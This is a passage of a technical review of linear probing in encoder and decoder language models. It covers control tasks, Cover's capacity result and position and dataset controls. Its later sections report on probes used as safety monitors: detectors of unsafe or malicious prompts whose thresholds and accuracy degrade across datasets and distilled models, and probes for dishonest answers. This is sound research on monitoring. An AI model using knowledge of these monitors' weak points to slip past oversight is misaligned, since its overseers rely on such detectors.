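The two findings conflict very little, because Holmes compares scores at the last layer and Li and Subramani compare how scores change across layers. Li and Subramani's figures also contain the kind of gap that Holmes found. BERT-base leads GPT-2 Small on inflection by 4.2 points at the last layer but by only 0.6 in the middle. BERT-large leads GPT-2 Large by 3.7 points at the last layer and 0.7 in the middle. A researcher who probed only the last layer would therefore conclude that GPT-2 encodes inflection distinctly worse than BERT, even though their scores are almost equal in the middle layers.

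Neither study was designed to explain the Holmes gap, so what follows is inference from their results and the work on decoders described earlier.

**The choice of the last layer** is the best-supported explanation for GPT-2. In edge probing, where the probe can draw on every layer, the first GPT trailed BERT-base by only 1.9 points on average. But not every decoder shows a drop at the last layer. Goldfish has the same number of parameters as GPT-2 Small and far less training, yet it scores 94.9% on inflection at the last layer, nearly the same as BERT-base. Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 score slightly higher than BERT-base. Learning to predict the next token evidently doesn't necessarily make inflection hard to decode from the last layer. The choice of layer could account for much of the gap in Holmes if the small decoders there resemble GPT-2, but less of it if they resemble Goldfish.

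**Missing context on the right.** The mask probably lowers decoders' scores a little on many tasks. The 0.6-point gap in the middle layers is a rough upper limit on this effect for inflection, though inflection rarely depends on later words. For parts of speech, BehnamGhader and colleagues gained only 1 to 1.5 points by removing the mask and retraining. Li and Subramani also cite a study by Acs and colleagues, who probed two multilingual encoders on 247 tasks in 42 languages and found that the words before a target help more with its morphology than the words after it, which are the ones the mask hides. These effects look too small to make a decoder much worse at grammar, but a winning rate magnifies a small disadvantage that recurs on nearly every dataset.

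**Training data.** The amount of text does not seem to be decisive, since Goldfish does well after only 200 million tokens, but the kind of text might be. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books and GPT-2 on web pages, and many probing datasets consist of edited prose. Neither study can separate the effect of the kind of text from that of architecture.

The encoders and decoders in the main Holmes comparison are all small, so a difference in size is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Small size may still hurt decoders more than encoders. The Pythia decoders improved sharply in morphology and syntax as size increased, but Holmes included no large encoders to test for the same improvement.

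How researchers fit the probe may also matter. BehnamGhader and colleagues also probed the last layer, using briefly trained classifiers, and found that decoders ranked above encoders. The two studies have similar designs but reached opposite rankings, so last-layer comparisons seem sensitive to small differences in method.

Results from instruction tuning also suggest that winning rates can exaggerate small differences in probing scores. In Holmes, instruction tuning changed decoders' winning rates in morphology by −8 to +26 points. Li and Subramani probed six decoders before and after instruction tuning, and last-layer accuracy on inflection never changed by more than 1.6 points. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

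### A cleaner comparison

To isolate the effect of the mask, researchers need an encoder and a decoder of the same size trained on the same data. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller et al., 2025) introduced the Ettin suite, which provides such pairs. Li and Subramani's 25 models do not include one, and Holmes predates the suite.

The paired models would still differ in both training task and mask. But with data and size held constant, the remaining explanations lead to different predictions. If the gap comes from probing the last layer, it should shrink when each model is probed at its best layer, chosen on development data. If it comes from missing context, it should persist at the best layer and be concentrated in words like "to", whose tag depends on what follows. It should also shrink when the encoder's input is cut off after the target word.

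If a gap remained at the best layer for words whose left-hand context determines the tag, the decoder would be encoding less about parts of speech, or encoding it in a form that a linear probe cannot recover. Neither the Holmes results nor the layer profiles are enough to establish that yet.

### Probing with minimal pairs

Researchers also use minimal pairs to test what decoders encode about grammar. The probe receives hidden states from one sentence of a pair and predicts whether that sentence is acceptable, rather than predicting a word's tag. Li and Subramani report that He and colleagues probed GPT-2 this way in 2024 and found that it captures syntactic structure in the first third of its layers. Pure syntax was easier to decode than morphology or phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning.

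That order is the reverse of a simple pipeline, in which morphology should come before syntax. The difference probably comes from the task. The inflection probes show that reading "plural" from "prints" is easy. To recognize that "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina" is wrong, the model must compare the grammatical number of "prints" with the form of the verb. Both tasks could be called morphology, but a high score on the first is weak evidence of ability on the second.

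The causal mask also makes minimal pairs harder to probe. In the example, the acceptable and unacceptable versions are identical up to "vase", so a decoder's hidden states for the first five words are identical too. Only the states at the verb and at "Nina" can differ. If the probe reads the average over the sentence, the five identical states dilute that difference. In an encoder, all seven states can change when the verb does, so the average may carry a stronger signal.

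Holmes includes acceptability datasets built from BLiMP, and its probes average the hidden states when a task concerns a whole sentence. This could put decoders at a disadvantage on those datasets even if they represent a grammatical error well at the verb. The published winning rates are not enough to determine how large any such effect is, but probing the last token as well as the average would give some idea.

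Waldis and colleagues also compared the probes with direct questions on the same BLiMP tasks. The two methods' rankings of the models were almost unrelated (Kendall's τ = 0.05), and most models scored below chance on the questions. The researchers conclude that prompts cannot replace probes. The low correlation supports this, but it cannot show which method measures grammar. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences in each pair would be a more natural check, and Agarwal and colleagues found that these probabilities were also largely unrelated to syntax probe scores.

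### Other languages

English has little inflection, so it is a fairly easy test. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments in Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. Accuracy on inflection exceeded 90% at most depths in every language except Turkish, where it was about 80% to 90%. The Chinese result probably means little, because Chinese words hardly inflect. German and Russian are harder tests, and selectivity was highest in those two languages.

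In Turkish, probe accuracy on the lexeme fell from 95% in the early layers to 25% in the late ones, while in Russian and Chinese it stayed between 60% and 80%. The researchers relate the Turkish errors to the language's many rare word forms. A Turkish noun can take a long string of suffixes, so each form appears only a few times in the probe's training data, if at all.

These results extend the English pattern to five more languages, but they don't compare encoder-only with decoder-only models in those languages. The researchers used Goldfish and Qwen2.5 models, which are all decoders, and mT5, which has both an encoder and a decoder, but no encoder-only model. Evidence on encoders comes from separate work. Acs and colleagues, for example, found that two multilingual encoders represent morphology and syntax strongly. Encoders and decoders therefore both appear to encode inflection well across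 languages, though the studies used different data and probes.

Li and Subramani cite a 2025 study by Dang and colleagues, in which linear probes predicted morphology from mT5 and the related ByT5 as accurately as MLPs did. In Li and Subramani's own experiments, linear probes were also at least as selective as MLPs in most models. Turkish was again an exception, since MLPs were sometimes more selective there, particularly on the lexeme. A researcher who chose linear probes because they had worked well for English could therefore miss something in Turkish.

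### Does the order of the layers carry over?

Tenney and colleagues described BERT as a pipeline, with parts of speech handled in earlier layers and coreference in later ones, but Niu and colleagues disputed whether layer depth explains even BERT well. Finding a clear pipeline in decoders would therefore be more a discovery than a replication.

Li and Subramani's comparison cannot settle the question because it tracks only two properties, neither of which concerns sentence meaning. Holmes has the right range of tasks, from morphology to discourse, but covers only the last layer. The obvious next step would be to combine the two designs and test many tasks at every layer.

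The evidence suggests that syntax may become readable somewhat earlier in decoders than in BERT. Work by He and colleagues places it in the first third of GPT-2, and Agarwal and colleagues' syntax probes did best in the first half of most of their models, whereas the structural probe worked best at layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base. Cheng and colleagues found a phase in the early to middle layers of Llama and OLMo in which hidden states spread over many dimensions. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that the move from surface features to abstract ones happens earlier than in older models. However, these studies measured different things, and Agarwal and colleagues subtracted the input vectors from the hidden states, which the BERT studies did not do. Such choices could easily produce a difference of a few layers.

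### Which findings recur?

The table lists the main findings on encoders alongside the closest evidence on decoders. "Partly" means the result recurs in some models or in a weaker form.

| Finding on encoders | Recurs in decoders? | Evidence on decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes read inflection accurately, best in the middle layers | Yes | Li and Subramani, though the word alone gives most of the score |
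| The identity of the word fades with depth | Partly | Clear in GPT-2; newer decoders recover some of it in later layers |
| An intermediate layer usually beats the last | Yes | Skean and colleagues; Popovič and Färber's type probes |
| Last-layer probes do well on morphology and syntax | Partly | Weaker in small decoders in Holmes; GPT-2 falls at the top but Goldfish does not |
| Probes recover dependency links | Yes | Agarwal and colleagues, though better probes did not go with better grammar |
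| Syntax becomes readable before meaning | Unclear | Weak even for BERT; Li and Subramani's published version does not test it |
| Removing part of speech harms word prediction | Yes | Belrose and colleagues, though the removal did other damage |
| Phrase boundaries are readable but not used at the last layer | Untested | Elazar and colleagues tested only BERT |
| Information about a writer's age and gender is spread across the layers | Unclear | Studies of decoders used different texts, labels and probes |

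The findings that recur most reliably concern single words. They are also the least informative about what a decoder has learned, because the word itself supplies much of the answer. Coreference, semantic roles and relations would be a better test, because context made a large difference on those tasks in BERT. The first GPT's edge-probing average is little help, because that model dates from 2018 and an average over nine tasks can hide a large gap on one of them.

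Findings about what information a model uses are harder to carry over than findings about what a probe can decode. Part-of-speech information mattered most near the top of BERT, but whether the same is true of a decoder will not be known until someone removes that information from one layer at a time. A decoder might well need it earlier, since it has to use each word's hidden state to predict the next word.

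## Have the safeguards been tested on decoder-only models?

Hewitt and Liang developed control tasks on ELMo, whose hidden states have 1,024 dimensions. BERT-base has 768, Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models have 8,192. Wider hidden states give a linear probe more weights, so a probe that is fairly simple on BERT may be able to memorize a great deal on Llama.

### What a linear probe can fit at each width

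The table gives the number of weights in a linear probe for 45 part-of-speech tags. The last column gives the number of examples that a two-label probe can fit perfectly, however the examples are labeled.

| Width | Weights for 45 tags | Examples it can always fit |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 34,605 | 769 |
| 4,096 | 184,365 | 4,097 |
| 8,192 | 368,685 | 8,193 |

The last column follows from a result Thomas Cover published in 1965. A linear probe can separate any two-way labeling of *n* hidden states in *d* dimensions if *n* is at most *d* + 1 and the states are in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on for each dimension below *d*.

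To see why, write each label *y*ᵢ as +1 or −1 and look for weights that satisfy

*w*·*h*ᵢ + *b* = *y*ᵢ

for every example. This gives *n* equations in *d* + 1 unknowns, which are the *d* weights and *b*. General position makes the equations independent, so they have a solution whenever *n* is no larger than *d* + 1. The probe's score then has the correct sign for every example.

For larger *n*, Cover's formula gives the number of labelings that a linear probe can separate:

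2 × Σₖ C(*n* − 1, *k*), with *k* running from 0 to *d*

where C(*n* − 1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n* − 1. For four points in two dimensions, this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two that fail give opposite corners the same label. The share falls to exactly half when *n* is twice *d* + 1, and soon afterwards to almost nothing. With 2,000 examples, a linear probe can fit practically none of the possible labelings at width 768 and all of them at width 4,096.

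A probe trained on 2,000 texts with Llama 3.1 8B could reach 100% training accuracy even on labels assigned by coin flip, unless regularization prevents it. Training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model encodes the property being probed. That evidence has to come from held-out examples, and its strength depends on how the researcher chose them.

Wider hidden states might also weaken control tasks. If every word type had one fixed vector, a linear probe could memorize random two-way labels for 769 types at width 768 and for 4,097 at width 4,096. Accuracy on the random labels would rise with width, and selectivity would tend to fall. Real hidden states vary with context, so it would take an experiment to show whether this happens.

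### Control tasks on larger models

In *Holmes*, the largest probing benchmark, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues computed selectivity only for models with 10 million to 200 million parameters, to save computation, so the selectivity figures provide no check on the results for Pythia 12B or Llama 2 70B. The average selectivity was 0.31, close to an ordinary result for an encoder. For example, in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) trained an MLP on RoBERTa-base that labeled 96% of words with the right part of speech and 63% with the right random tag, for a selectivity of 33 points.

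Waldis and colleagues mention no such size limit for compression, which averaged 1.9. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, since uneven label frequencies alone can produce a higher value. They also found that datasets with higher probe scores had higher selectivity (Kendall's τ = 0.65), and took this as strong evidence that the scores are reliable. But if accuracy on the random labels stays near chance, selectivity is roughly the score minus a constant, so the two are bound to correlate.

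Li and Subramani ran control tasks on decoders with up to 8 billion parameters. Selectivity for inflection was between 0.4 and 0.6 in most languages. For lexemes it was much lower, and one version of their paper describes it as near zero. Inflection probes therefore pass this check on models up to 40 times larger than any for which *Holmes* computed selectivity.

Their models range in width from 768 to 4,096, but they did not test whether selectivity falls as width increases. Comparing the models would not isolate the effect of width, because their tokenizers also differ. BERT's tokenizer split 7% of the English words in their data, GPT-2's 42% and Llama 3.1's 36%. When a word is split, the probe has to identify it from the hidden state of its last piece, which probably makes random labels harder to memorize. This could raise selectivity in decoders and hide an effect of width. A better test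 would use one model, project its hidden states onto 768 random directions, and compare selectivity before and after.

Researchers have run several other safeguards on decoders of 7 billion parameters or more. The table gives an example of each.

| Safeguard | Decoder | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word type | Llama 3.1 8B | Li and Subramani |
| Nearly untrained network | Pythia 6.9B after one training step | Li and Subramani |
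| Shuffled labels | Gemma 2 9B | Tumurchuluun and colleagues |
| Text-only baseline | Llama 2 70B | Garg |
| Removing the property | LLaMA 30B | Belrose and colleagues |

### Why random labels fail for whole texts

Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 conversations by coin flip and trains a linear probe on 800 of them. At width 4,096, the probe can fit all 800 labels, but it will score about 50% on the other 200 because nothing it memorized applies to them. A probe too simple to memorize the 800 labels would also score about 50%. If both probes score 80% on the real labels, both have a selectivity of 30 points, so the control task does not distinguish between them.

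Control tasks work well for words because the same words recur in the test data, whereas whole sentences and conversations rarely do. *Holmes* also used random labels for sentence-level tasks, but selectivity there mainly measures how far the score is above chance.

A control for longer texts needs something else that recurs in both the training and test data, such as a position in the text, a topic or a source.

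### Controlling for position

A probe trained on many tokens from each text can sometimes predict the label from a token's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed two control tasks for this problem. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve questions from 25 tasks by writing out their reasoning. They then substituted the hidden state at each reasoning token for the last hidden state of a prompt that asked for only the answer. If the model answered correctly, they labeled the substituted hidden state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the hidden state.

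Hidden states from early in the reasoning are more often labeled "recovering", so a probe could do fairly well by estimating each state's position. The origin control gives all hidden states at one position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang gave every occurrence of a word the same random tag. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among hidden states at the same position.

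Suppose there are 20 questions, and 6 of the 20 hidden states at position 10 are recovering, compared with 2 of the 20 at position 100. A probe that uses only the position would rank every state at position 10 above every state at position 100, for an AUC of 0.66. Shuffling the labels within each position keeps the counts at 6 and 2, so this probe would still score 0.66 and have zero selectivity. If a probe distinguishes the recovering states at position 10 from the others there, that ability would no longer improve its score after the shuffle.

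The table gives the average AUC over the 25 tasks.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

On Llama, the probes beat chance by 0.336, and position alone accounts for about 0.05 of that. All 50 probes had a lower AUC with shuffled labels than with real ones, though on one task, Causal Judgement, Qwen's probe was barely above chance with the real labels (0.524).

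Neither control rules out that the probe detects easy questions. In 350 of the 9,120 questions, none of Llama's hidden states were recovering, so success rates clearly differ between questions. Shuffling within positions also breaks the link between a question and its labels, so a probe that recognized features of easy questions would still pass this control. Shuffling the labels among the hidden states of one question would test for this, because each question would keep its success rate.

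### Holding out questions, topics and datasets

Llama's reasoning produced an average of 185 hidden states per question, and neighboring ones are very similar. Mehrafarin and Konstas put all the hidden states from a question on the same side of the train-test split, because a random split would have left nearly every test example with very similar ones in the training data. They also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks. The probes beat chance in 587 of 600 probe-task pairings on each model, but their average AUC fell to 0.66 on Llama and 0.63 on Qwen, so much of what they had learned was specific to one task.

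Holding out topics can remove a known shortcut. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* uses pairs of safe and unsafe prompts that contain the same alarming words, such as questions about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. The study holds out the safe and unsafe prompts together, so the probe cannot learn from its training labels whether "kill" usually signals an unsafe prompt, and the word does not distinguish the two classes in the test data.

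The same design would suit a probe for a user's age. A researcher could leave conversations about job hunting out of the training data and test the probe only on them. The test conversations would then all share a topic, so the probe could not tell younger users from older ones by detecting that topic.

A stricter test holds out a whole dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so anything that identified the dataset, such as email formatting, often revealed the label. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the raw hidden states with 89% accuracy.

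The probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and test data, and 0.997 on the test sets that some of the datasets provide. But when Fomin trained on all the datasets except one and tested on that one, repeating this for each dataset, the AUC was 0.912. The provided test sets, which contain unseen prompts from familiar datasets, did not reveal this drop. Across four decoders with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower when the test dataset was left out of training.

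The datasets with only one label do not explain the whole gap. On five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the probe had not seen the dataset in training.

Some of the drop in AUC may come from how Fomin calculated it. A dataset with only one label has no AUC of its own, so the calculation pools predictions from different probes, one for each held-out dataset. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. The accuracy figures do not have this problem, although a poorly placed threshold can lower them too.

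### Does a trained probe work on another model?

Training the same kind of probe on a new model is routine, but reusing an existing probe's weights is a harder test. A probe trained on BERT-base cannot run on Llama, because it takes 768 numbers as input and Llama's hidden states have more. A probe can be reused when the new model was made by further training the old one and has the same width.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tests this on four base models, using probes that detect unsafe prompts. It applies each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One is a distilled model, made by further training the base model on text from a stronger model, and the other is an instruction-tuned chat model. The table gives the AUC of each reused probe and of a new probe trained on the successor.

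| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled, reused | Distilled, new | Chat, reused | Chat, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The study's main finding is that the reused probes did about as well on the successors as on the base models. Comparing the reused probe with a new one is more useful for deciding whether to retrain. The new probe scored higher in all eight cases, by between 0.006 and 0.033, so reusing a probe lowers the score slightly.

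The probes kept most of their accuracy although the hidden states had changed considerably. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17° to 35°. To see what such a rotation might cost, suppose that the scores for each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Then

AUC = Φ(*s* / √2)

where *s* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The new probe on the distilled Llama has an AUC of 0.930, so *s* is about 2.09. Rotating the probe away by 35.1° would multiply *s* by cos 35.1°, or 0.82, and reduce the AUC to 0.89. The reused probe scored 0.897, slightly better than that.

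The study also tested whether the rotation was specific to safety. Following the idea behind control tasks, it built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most of these rotated about as much as the safety direction did under distillation. A large angle between two models' directions is therefore weak evidence that a probe has stopped working.

AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts, so if every score rises by the same amount, AUC stays the same even though more harmless prompts pass the threshold. On a second dataset, the probes on the base models wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them.

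Thresholds transferred badly between datasets as well. With a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the original data, the probes on the base models caught only 19% to 34% of those in the second dataset. Their AUC lead over the best text-only classifier also shrank, from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20. Changing the dataset therefore reduced the probes' performance more than changing the model did.

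### Training with very few positive examples

Cover's result implies that a probe with only a few hundred training examples and hidden states of 8,192 numbers can fit any labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes for dishonest answers on Llama 3.3 70B and for spam emails on Gemma 2 9B, with as few as one positive example. They also compared balanced training sets with sets that had many more negative examples.

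With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the available negatives (340 for dishonesty and 1,750 for spam) raised AUC on held-out data by an average of 0.055 for dishonesty and 0.045 for spam. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.007 for dishonesty and zero for spam. In the dishonesty experiment, even the larger training sets had far fewer examples than the hidden states had dimensions, so many boundaries could have fitted the examples perfectly. The extra negatives presumably helped exclude some of the bad ones.

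Tyagi and Heimersheim also trained spam probes on Qwen3 models of several sizes. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, even though those models' wider hidden states give a probe more capacity to memorize. Larger models may represent spam more clearly, which would outweigh the extra capacity.

These results are somewhat optimistic. The averages cover the five types of probe with the highest AUC, and a researcher with three positive examples could not reliably identify those five. The researchers also kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked, which probably made the task easier for a probe.

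The benefit of extra negatives did not carry over well to another dataset. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages, adding negative emails to the training data changed AUC by only +0.012 with 1 to 10 positives and by −0.011 with 50 to 150. With the threshold set to flag 1% of legitimate messages, adding negatives lowered the share of spam caught by 3 percentage points with 1 to 10 positives and by 6 with 50 to 150. A large set of negatives from one source may teach the probe what is normal for that source, which is of little use on messages from another.
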